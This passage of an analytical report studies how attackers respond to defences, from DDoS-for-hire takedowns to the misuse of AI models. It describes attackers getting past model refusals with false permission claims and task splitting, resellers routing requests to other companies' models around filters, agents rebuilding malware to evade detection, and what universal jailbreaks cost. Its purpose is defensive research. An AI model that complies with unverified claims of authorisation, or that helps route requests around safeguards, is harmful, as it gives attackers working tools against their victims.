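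In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used a similar model to study two later rounds of shutdowns. They had attack counts from four sources, data on visits to the seized websites, and messages from the services' Telegram channels. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose which services to seize.

| Event | Attacks compared with the expected number | Duration |
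|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums closes its market for attack services | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: a court sentences a man over the vDOS service | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police shut down Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: a court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet | 40% fewer | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
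| December 2022: police seize 49 domains and arrest seven people | 20% to 40% fewer | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 domains | No clear change | None |

Harsher sentences did not lead to larger drops in attacks. In April 2017 a British court sentenced a 19-year-old to two years for running the Titaniumstresser service, and attacks did not fall measurably. Eight months later another British court gave the vDOS defendant a suspended sentence, and attacks were lower for three weeks. Collier and colleagues conclude that reports of sentences have no consistent effect.

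Their method probably makes the match between events and drops look closer than it is. They picked out periods because attacks were low, and with more than a dozen police actions and court cases in three years, some event was likely to fall near each period. The events also overlap. Police in 13 countries arrested 34 people, mainly customers, in December 2016, when attacks were already low after the HackForums closure. The eight-week drop after the Mirai sentencing ended just as the FBI seized the 15 domains, so part of the drop after the seizure may be a continuation of the earlier drop.

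Differences between countries make a causal link more likely. After the Webstresser shutdown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, which rarely extradites suspects. In the Netherlands, attacks rose by 146 percent for four weeks. Collier and colleagues suspect this was revenge, because Dutch police had led the operation.

### A few thousand pounds of adverts

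The best-controlled experiment used adverts instead of arrests. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency used Google adverts to tell people in the UK who searched for attack services that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost of the adverts at a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on the UK grew throughout 2017, stopped growing when the adverts began, and started growing again a few months after the adverts ended. Attacks on the United States, where nobody saw the adverts, kept rising, slightly faster than before. The comparison only holds if customers mostly attack people in their own country, which is plausible because many attacks are over quarrels between gamers. The vDOS sentence, also in Britain, came in the same month the adverts began, but its effect in other countries lasted only about three weeks. Similar adverts in other European countries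 had mixed results.

The adverts did not make arrest any more likely. Collier and colleagues think they worked because many young customers believed that buying an attack was practically legal. Customers evidently took few precautions. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar disguise, and none through the anonymity network Tor. The formula's q and L therefore have to be the attacker's own estimates of the risk, which can be far from the real values.

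Professionals already know that advertising fraud is a crime, so they would learn nothing from a warning. Adverts like these probably work only on people who are new to an activity and unsure whether it is illegal.

### The second round of seizures

In December 2022 police seized 48 services, about half of those operating. Twenty-three never returned under a recognisable name. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a nearly identical web address. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, including nine they had already seized in December, and all 11 returned.

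The operators had also become faster. After the first round, the typical service took eight hours to get a working site up after registering a new domain, and after the second it took two. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round may have driven out the less committed operators and left those willing to tolerate a lot of disruption. But the second round was also much smaller, so its effect on the number of attacks would have been harder to detect anyway.

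Even the December drop may be partly seasonal. Two of the four sources also recorded significantly fewer attacks around Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing.

A web address costs a few dollars, but these services lost most of their customers when they lost one. Their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones. In the table of defences, whatever was expensive to lose also took a long time to replace. A software seller who lost a bank account lost both a deposit and weeks of trade, so we cannot tell which of the two made sellers quit. Separating the effects of money and delay would require a defence that imposes a large fine but lets the attacker start again the same day, or one that causes a long delay with no financial loss.

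### Customers need to find the alternative

The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, although the seized services did not get their visitors back. New, small services opened, and customers presumably moved to them. Many customers already knew of more than one service, since about a quarter of the IP addresses that visited one seized site also visited another.

The HackForums closure had the longest effect in the table, although it took no services offline. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent. Customers had used it to find and compare services, and a replacement forum attracted only about 800 members before it too closed. An alternative is of little use to people who cannot find or do not trust it. In 2022 the National Crime Agency exploited this distrust by running fake attack services, which told visitors who signed up that the police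 were behind them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that customers who worry the next site might be a police trap have a reason to give up.

Small inconveniences can also stop people from switching. When PayPal closed the accounts of attack services, vDOS asked its customers to pay in Bitcoin, but only 11 percent of those who had used PayPal did so, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The service probably remained profitable. Online pharmacies also struggled to persuade customers to pay by anything but card. Sellers have much more reason than their customers to put up with inconvenience, so a defence may work better if it inconveniences the customers.

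Professional attackers seem to look further for alternatives, but the evidence is weaker. For instance, the advertising fraudsters who moved to phone apps may have been following advertisers' money rather than avoiding the seller lists.

### How soon attackers notice a failure

Someone who submits a wrong CAPTCHA answer finds out within seconds, and a shop learns that its bank account has been closed as soon as orders fail. Spammers get less information. They cannot see whether a message reached the inbox or the junk folder, and because few recipients would have bought anything anyway, a lack of sales is only weak evidence that messages were filtered.

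Some attackers do not notice for a long time that their attacks have stopped working. In March 2023, three months after the first seizures, one customer's software began sending about 500 orders a day to a seized attack service and continued for six weeks. Vu and colleagues think the customer was probably reselling attacks and had not noticed that the orders did nothing.

Quick feedback should help attackers adapt, but these cases cannot confirm that it does. The investigators of 3ve clearly thought it would, since they worked in secret, but the case ended in arrests, so nobody can tell how much the secrecy contributed. CAPTCHA customers got quick feedback, but they could also buy answers cheaply, which would explain their persistence just as well. Payment blocking does show that quick feedback is not enough, because sellers knew immediately that they had lost their bank and some still could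 not replace it.

### Attackers who only seem to quit

An apparent drop in attacks may just mean that researchers can no longer detect them. Collier and colleagues' decoy computers record only attacks that bounce off other machines. From March 2019 the decoys' count stayed roughly flat, while the services' own published totals kept growing. The researchers believe that services were moving to botnets, which send traffic straight to the victim, so the decoys don't record it. Someone with only the decoy data would have thought the FBI's success lasted longer than it did.

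It is also unclear how many of the 23 services that disappeared in December 2022 really quit. Two of their operators openly gave up, offering their domains and code for sale or looking for freelance work. The other 21 went quiet, and some could be behind the new services that opened in the following weeks. Software sellers who refused researchers' test orders also looked closed. Such mistakes are less likely when researchers have several independent measurements and the attackers' own messages, but most of the seven defences have only one good source.

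Seven defences are also a very small sample for comparing five conditions, especially when the conditions change together. Many rules would fit the table, and a rule written after the outcomes are known is bound to fit. Researchers studied these cases because they were measurable, which favours large trades with public prices. The DDoS-for-hire services and the exploited flaws are a partial check because they come from other kinds of crime, but they too influenced the rule that follows.

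### A rule that can fail

The rule covers only attackers who want money or a cheap service, because there is little evidence about people who want to cause harm for its own sake. The time limits are rough estimates from the recoveries described above. The rule leaves out feedback because no case isolates its effect.

1. Attackers keep evading a defence while a success earns more than it costs them, and most stop within a few months once it does not. This is wrong if most of them keep paying for evasion at a loss for longer than that, or leave a clearly profitable method unused.
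2. When somebody sells evasion by the use, blocking one method at a time drives few customers away. This is wrong if such blocking keeps the price of working evasion at twice its old level for six months, or closes most of the sellers.
3. When a defence destroys only things that attackers can replace cheaply within days, abuse recovers within about four months. This is wrong if such a defence, without arrests, keeps abuse below half its old level for six months.
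4. When attackers know of a target that pays as well and lacks the defence, most of them switch to it and do not build a new means of evasion. This is wrong if most of them build one anyway.
5. A police action drives out the less committed attackers the first time, and repeating it against those who remain achieves much less. This is wrong if a second action of the same size drives out as large a share as the first.

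## Cybercriminals and AI models that refuse

The rule is based on attacks on email providers, websites and advertisers, so cases of AI misuse are an independent test of it. Ordinary cybercriminals are a good starting point because, like spammers, they want money for as little work as possible. They use AI models mainly to write and run code, and a model may refuse if it detects what they are doing.

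### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log the user's requests on the user's own computer. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected such logs from attackers and published its analysis in August 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. Normally only the AI company can read these conversations, so the logs give outsiders a rare chance to check how well refusals work.

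Refusals worked poorly. Most attackers got what they wanted by claiming to have permission, for example by saying they owned the system they were attacking, and the model often complied without proof. Some presented the attack as an exercise, and others split it into parts that looked harmless. Talos found no elaborate jailbreaks and saw the same weakness across models and tools. Google had described attackers using similar excuses in November 2025, such as claiming to be students.

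An excuse takes no work to develop (F) and perhaps a minute to type (c), so even a petty criminal can use one. The logs don't show how much these attackers would spend if excuses stopped working, because few of them were ever in that situation.

Talos does not report the number of logs or the share of requests that the models refused, so readers cannot calculate a rate from its "most." It describes about ten operations in detail, and for one of them it recovered the attacker's files but no conversation.

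Developers cannot simply make the models stricter, because honest security testers make many of the same requests as cybercriminals. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support security testing. One set of logs seems to belong to a legitimate researcher working on a program that paid $100 to $1,600 per flaw. The researcher's claim of permission was apparently true, but a model with access only to the conversation has little to distinguish it from a false one.

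### What attackers did after a refusal

One attacker asked a model for DDoS software, saying he was testing the protection on his home network, and the model wrote it. The model started refusing only later, probably because of how many machines were connecting. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model continued to refuse even though he repeatedly said they were his own test machines.

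By then he had a basic version of what he wanted, so the refusals did not prevent the investment. But he could hardly program, so he needed the model's help whenever something broke, while a better programmer would have fixed the software himself. Late refusals therefore made the software harder for him to keep running, which could matter in a trade where customers pay $10 to $20 a month.

In another case, a bulk mailer was building a system to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" but dropped its objection when he said the recipients had once been users of his website. It accepted this claim without evidence and suggested an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted it.

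After talking the model out of its objection, the mailer ran into an older defence that he could not get around by persuasion. His messages failed email authentication, and Gmail began to limit how many it would accept.

Only one of the attackers Talos describes clearly switched models. He was a Spanish speaker looking for flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram, the messaging service, some of which hold cryptocurrency. He spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model that refused, then moved to an "uncensored" model, one without such refusals. It completed the work quickly, and in at least one case his AI agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. This fits the fourth part of the rule, that attackers prefer an unprotected alternative to building a new means of evasion, but it is a single case.

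Refusals were also inconsistent. A Portuguese-speaking user, who may have been doing some legitimate testing, left records of 64 sessions. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and refused to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions it accepted a short claim of ownership and then attacked the site. One password attack tried about 1.9 million guesses, none of which worked.

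A model that refuses inconsistently helps an attacker who can ask again. If a model refused a request nine times out of ten, and each attempt were independent, the attacker would need ten attempts on average. That might take ten minutes if the company did not restrict the account first.

More skilled attackers used setups that made refusals rare. A Russian-speaking fraudster wrote his claim of permission into the assistant's standing instructions, so he did not have to repeat it. The operators of a system called Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which was given the overall aim, and Talos found almost no sign of refusals. The operators would probably have built most of Hephaestus even if no model ever refused, because dividing the work also let the attacks run unattended.

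Beginners often had more trouble with the rest of the crime than with getting past the model. Talos found that they could produce tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them. One moderately skilled attacker used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. He had a list of 9,180 possible targets, and the files Talos recovered came from 54 of them, about 0.6 percent.

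### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The typical account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

About two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malicious software. Refusals evidently did not drive these users away, although the totals may include requests that Claude refused. The study counts techniques, but it does not count refusals or measure how much effort users put into getting past them.

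"Defense evasion" appeared in 84 percent of the accounts. In ATT&CK, the term means hiding from the victim's security software, so the figure doesn't measure attempts to evade Claude's safeguards.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. More attackers were using Claude inside networks they had already broken into, whereas earlier they had used it mostly for preparation. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

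Talos judged how good attackers' finished tools were and concluded that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI can do for him. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which includes harm that had not happened yet. The results seem to conflict because the two groups measured different things. A beginner can get a lot of dangerous help from Claude and still fail to make money from it.

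Anthropic has since begun to route some requests through a program that verifies security professionals, when both attackers and defenders make such requests. This resembles moving from a CAPTCHA to a phone check. An attacker can easily claim in a conversation to have permission, but proving it would take forged documents or somebody else's verified account.

### Who ends up in these records

Talos could read only the logs of people who left them exposed. Careful attackers are probably missing from those logs, and they may use better jailbreaks or have moved to models that nobody monitors. Talos's finding that attackers do not bother with elaborate evasion may therefore apply mainly to careless ones.

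Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify techniques. Somebody who asked for malware once and gave up after a refusal would rarely have qualified, and would also have left only a short log for Talos to find. Both samples therefore miss the people whom refusals stopped. They show that refusals failed against people who kept going, but not that refusals fail in general.

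A third source, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that these cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They can show that a kind of misuse is possible, but not how common it is.

The publishers also have their own interests. AI companies can describe only the attackers they caught, which makes their monitoring look effective. Cisco sells security products, and Biasini advised companies to build their own safeguards rather than trust the models'.

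An AI company could fill much of the gap with data it already has. It could take every account that its model refused to help with a cyberattack in one week, then count how many rephrased the request, how many got help and how many never returned, though it would not know where those users went.

### Stolen accounts at up to 97 percent off

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a threat report dated September 8, covers both access to models and their use. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average price of stolen access to Gemini, Claude and various coding tools more than doubled this year on underground markets. Google also described attackers who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. Criminals have reason to steal access to a model if it can save them that much work.

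The doubled price is still low. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the *Financial Times* that sellers offer access at discounts of up to 97 percent (interview summarised in 龙, *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*). Individual subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month, so the largest discount would bring the most expensive down to $6. Some sellers replace an account for free if the AI company bans it. Gizmodo describes others that offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees.

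When customers of such a seller are banned, they lose little more than the time spent waiting for a new account. The loss on detection (L) falls mostly on the seller, who can replace a stolen account cheaply, so the third part of the rule predicts that abuse will recover quickly.

Many attackers steal API keys instead of buying from a seller. These keys are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic explains that a stolen key has resale value, gives the thief free computing power and makes the attack look like the owner's activity. One attacker, a French speaker who targeted European political parties, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. He had written a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys and switched between those that still worked. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about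 three weeks to attack other organisations.

A thief who uses a stolen key heavily is likely to lose it sooner, because the owner sees the bill. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims facing hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns that a bill can reach $100,000 in minutes. Thieves therefore face the choice Schechter and Smith described between stealing patiently and stealing fast. By switching between many keys, the French speaker could use a lot of computing power without running up a conspicuous bill for any one owner.

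Stolen logins expire too. Okta, which sells login systems, examined data that malware had copied from 5,871 computers and found 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts. Each token could let a thief into an account without a password, but only 164 (29 percent) were still valid on August 2, 2026. The tokens came from 404 of the computers, or about one in fifteen, so thieves still have a large supply.

Other attackers use free trials. In May 2026 Google described automated systems that open an account, use up its trial and then switch to a new account. CAPTCHA farms were already receiving thousands of requests for OpenAI's site in 2023, apparently for the same purpose. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that criminals also resell the access they get from trial credits.

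A stolen account does not get an attacker past refusals, because the model has the same training on every account. Attackers buy these accounts for the lower price and for protection against misuse monitoring. A stolen account may also reduce refusals slightly, since GPT-6 Astra refuses more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged, and an account with a clean history would avoid that. Posts on criminal forums suggest that price matters most. Sophos, a security company, found newcomers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, in one case as a way to save money, and their posts quickly attracted interest. These are only a few posts, but they fit the Talos logs, in which attackers could get past refusals for free and had no reason to pay for a jailbreak.

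If blocking had doubled the price for six months, that would count against the second part of the rule, but Google links this year's rise to growing demand. Bans may have contributed by shortening the life of each account. To find out, someone would have to buy accounts regularly and record how long they work, as researchers did with fake Google accounts.

At least one criminal group evidently thought a stronger model was worth a lot of effort, even though weaker ones were available for a few dollars. These Russian-speaking criminals had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. They then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

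### Uncensored models and criminal chatbots

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. Users can remove its refusals through further training, and no company can ban them from using it. The main cost is computing power, and Hultquist said that some groups now avoid paying for it by running their own models on corporate cloud servers they have broken into.

Yet Axios reports that the attackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, which run only on the developer's servers. This is consistent with the fourth part of the rule, which applies when the alternative serves the attacker equally well. Closed models are generally more capable, and these attackers needed only an excuse to keep using them. If refusals became much harder to get past with an excuse, more attackers would presumably do what the Spanish speaker did.

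Criminals can also subscribe to a chatbot advertised as answering anything. Williams's *Acting in Self-Defense* put the price of WormGPT and FraudGPT at about $200 a month and up in 2025. That is as much as the most expensive ordinary subscriptions and more than thirty times the price of the most heavily discounted account.

Buyers may not get a special model. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a service whose seller claimed it ran on its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial services. Like a CAPTCHA farm, the seller of such a chatbot evades safeguards for all its customers, but the companies it depends on can close its accounts.

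Criminal chatbots often don't last. WormGPT's developer shut down the original in August 2023, within weeks of it first getting wide press coverage, though others kept using the name. Customers are also easy to cheat. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but passed customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

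| Response to a refusal | Cost to the attacker | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make an excuse | About a minute | The model refuses later, or the company bans the account |
| Buy a stolen account | Perhaps $6 a month at the largest discount | The model still refuses, or the seller is a fraud |
| Steal an API key | The work of finding one | The model still refuses, or the owner notices the bill |
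| Run an uncensored model | Computing power, which some attackers steal | The model may be less capable |
| Subscribe to a criminal chatbot | From about $200 a month | The service closes or loses the model behind it |

Every cost in the table is trivial compared with a ransom demand of $1.5 million. Methbot's owner spent heavily on disguising his servers, but here even well-paid criminals spent almost nothing, because they did not need to. The size of the payoff limits what an attacker will spend, but how much he has to spend within that limit depends on the defence.

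Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or on Mythos, the group of its most capable models. It says safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos can do for an attacker. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable came out only in June 2026, less than three months before the period ended. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or used the newer ones without Anthropic noticing.

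### Fake dating apps and malware that AI rebuilds

Some misuse involves only requests that a model has no apparent reason to refuse. Anthropic's September cases include a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. The operators of such apps do not need a jailbreak, because a request for flirtatious messages from an invented character looks like ordinary roleplay. The harm occurs when they send the messages to people who believe the character is real and pay to continue.

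Stricter refusals would mostly annoy honest customers who enjoy roleplay. Misuse monitoring is more likely to catch romance fraud, since an account that conducts thousands of similar romances looks suspicious even if each message is innocent. App stores and payment companies see other parts of the fraud. The most effective defence may come from a company unconnected to the model, as it did when Gmail slowed down the bulk mailer.

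In the other case, evasion used to take a lot of work and AI reduced that work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and connects it to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software. When one did, the agents changed the software, rebuilt it and tested it again until no product detected it. The operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

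Security companies have long relied on the cost of such repairs. Once they could recognise a tool, attackers had to pay a programmer to change or replace it. The model by Allodi and colleagues predicts that attackers will stop reusing old exploits if a replacement costs almost nothing. Not all of the group's tools were exploits, but the same reasoning applies. Storm's programmers had automated the rewording of spam in 2008, and an AI agent can now do something similar for code.

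Anthropic does not say how long a rebuild took or what it cost, only that attackers can "at least in theory" now outpace new detections. The method works best against products that recognise particular pieces of code. Products that monitor what a program does, such as copying a browser's saved passwords, are harder to evade by rearranging the code.

The rule does not cover this group, because it was spying, not trying to make money. But ordinary criminals could use such agents for the same purpose. Of the 832 banned accounts, 65 percent had used Claude to disguise files or code, although few are likely to have automated the whole cycle.

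The group could make these repairs easily only while it had access to a capable model. When Anthropic disrupted the operation, the group had to find another account or model before its agents could continue. So the more work an attacker saves by using AI to evade other companies' defences, the more work he can put into evading the AI company's own.

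## Content filters on the most dangerous requests

Most attackers in the Talos logs got past refusals by claiming to have permission. That claim should not work against the content filter on Fable 5, which Anthropic designed to block password attacks, break-ins and exploit writing even for security testers who really do have permission. Anthropic does not yet have good enough controls to limit such help to people it knows. An attacker who wants this help has to evade the filter, go elsewhere or use a weaker model.

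### Why biology, chemistry and hacking

Strict filters block many honest users, so companies reserve them for subjects in which one successful misuse could do enormous damage. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biology tasks and might give somebody developing a weapon help unavailable elsewhere, so it released the model with almost all biology blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the filter and cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work.

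The hacking filter is narrower because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. It covers malware, exploits and sabotage, but Anthropic tries to let users find software flaws that other widely available models can also find. It does not cover fraud, CAPTCHA solving or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic has separate filters for some related requests.

OpenAI also puts its strongest filters on biology, chemistry and hacking. On GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations about these subjects, and a slower model then judges whether to block the answer. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult test, the system caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous biology examples and 80.6 percent of the hacking ones.

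Few attackers need only one answer, so a filter that misses one hacking request in five may be harder to beat than that rate suggests. OpenAI expects that somebody making a biological weapon would need repeated help with laboratory problems, and that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

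How much a filter hinders an attacker depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and the attacker has a nine in ten chance of getting past the filter at each one. If he can retry failed steps, he needs about 56 attempts on average instead of 50. If he loses the account and all his progress after a single failure, his chance of finishing is about half of one percent. The filter is therefore much harder to evade when the company also bans people who keep setting it off.

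With a universal jailbreak, an attacker incurs the fixed cost (F) only once and can use the same method at every step. Companies and outside testers therefore concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

Diverting a blocked request to a weaker model also lowers the payoff (g). With its hacking filter on, Fable 5 does about as well in cybersecurity tests as the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. Some attackers may find that performance good enough.

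### Five biology cases

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, so they faced both that ban and the biology filter.

In May 2026, the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, to be hosted by a military research institute, aimed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks of pain and fever, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to AI models. The scientists disliked having requests blocked, so the developer had set up the platform to use a competitor's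 model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the traffic's origin. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developer then added a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

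The platform evaded the country ban but switched to another company's model when it met the biology filter. Creating a new identity or sending a request to another company takes little effort, whereas beating the filter might have taken weeks of skilled work. The platform's quick return after the ban also fits the third part of the rule, since the ban destroyed only accounts and connections that were easy to replace. Like a CAPTCHA farm, the platform sold its customers a way around a safeguard, but it did so by switching models instead of evading the filter. A virologist could type a question without knowing or caring which company's model would answer it.

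A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an avian influenza virus adapts to mammals. Related strains have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between humans. Filters covered this work on the stronger models, so the researcher settled for weaker ones, using only Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5.

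Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also could not know whether the researcher took harder questions to a competitor, so the researcher may have partly switched providers rather than simply accepted less help.

In the other three cases, the users did not need to respond to the filter. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not block the work because the application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help somebody make a virus more harmful. The customer evaded the country ban by using the reseller and then got full help from a strong model.

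Two more researchers used Claude to catalogue venoms and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filter let most of this through, as Anthropic intended. It was built to stop novices from obtaining known weapons capable of catastrophic harm, and these researchers were studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports, but this may not have been an attempt to evade the filter, which was already allowing the work. Anthropic closed both researchers' accounts because they had evaded the country ban.

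Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer such help only to vetted users. Vetting would increase the loss on detection (L), since an institute that misuses its access could lose that access for all its staff. The vetting would have to be much harder to get around than the checks the platform's operator passed with new identities.

Anthropic reports no successful bypass of the biology filter in any of the five cases, which is encouraging, though a successful bypass is the outcome the company is least likely to notice. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science.

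### What $58 buys

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers, who work with FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards, published results for the leading models of four companies in July 2026. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 mostly public components, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these jailbreaks on requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one of these subjects.

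Among the random jailbreaks, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimated that finding one cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even among those the tester had designed.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | None found (over $14,200) |
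| Biological | None found (over $14,200) | None found (over $14,200) | None found (over $14,200) |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | None found (over $14,200) |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | None found (over $14,200) |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 | None found (over $14,200) |

The overall averages are lower than the figures for single subjects because a jailbreak for any of the five subjects counts towards them.

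These dollar figures are the cost of sending requests to the model. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries one jailbreak after another, testing each on eight requests. If a jailbreak works on at least half of them, he continues to about a hundred requests to check that it is reliable. He stops at the first jailbreak that passes this longer test. The cost is the price of a request multiplied by the number of requests per jailbreak and the number of jailbreaks he tries, with a correction for near-duplicates. An attacker who skipped the short test and ran every jailbreak on the full hundred would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

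This estimate is only part of F in the formula, because it assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of components, which took skilled people time to build. Skill also affects the search. Of the 500 jailbreaks the experienced tester designed, 77 percent (385) were universal for Grok, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. An attacker with that skill would spend less on requests, but the savings would be small compared with a specialist's pay.

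The estimate also omits the cost of replacing banned accounts, although an attacker who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents is likely to lose some. If the company checks identity documents, new accounts could easily cost more than the requests.

Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct. They required specific, usable instructions, but detailed instructions can still be wrong. A hacker can run the code to see whether it works, while somebody following instructions for a biological weapon would need a laboratory, materials and perhaps weeks to discover a mistake. The same jailbreak may therefore be much less useful to a novice in biology than to one in hacking.

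The biology results need particular caution because the automated grader missed a third of the biology answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked on every request would score only about 67 percent and fail the 75 percent test. The misses cannot have been that even, because ten of the tester's jailbreaks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, Grok 4.5 and Gemini may be less secure in biology than the table suggests.

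### Why $14,200 is not a guarantee

If a thousand random jailbreaks all fail, the share that would work is probably below about three in a thousand. Timm and colleagues conclude from this, with 95 percent confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. The bound is the same in every case where they found none because it reflects how long they searched, so it can't be used to compare the strength of different filters.

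FAR.AI's result applies only to an attacker who searches as FAR.AI did. It left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, which it expects to work better against the best-protected models but cost more. According to OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used more sophisticated testing on GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. FAR.AI had found none for the same model.

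AISI's testers had advantages that criminals lack. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and could see the filter's results in real time. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing would find similar ones.

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best universal jailbreak it found succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the filters, and on none after OpenAI improved the filters. At an assumed $1 an hour, the search would have cost more than $700,000, far beyond most criminals' budgets. But if a method from somebody else's search leaks, attackers can use it for almost nothing.

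AISI's published figures are in expert time, not dollars. In December 2025, AISI reported that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher. The talk also put the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that companies protect different subjects unevenly. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

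Seven hours of a specialist's time at an assumed $200 an hour costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. The bound does not apply to experts because they do not search at random. But few people have these skills, and most of those who do can earn a good living legally. An ordinary criminal may find it harder to find and trust such a person than to pay them. Any company that uses such a figure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, has to specify which attacker the figure applies to.

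### Going to the least protected company

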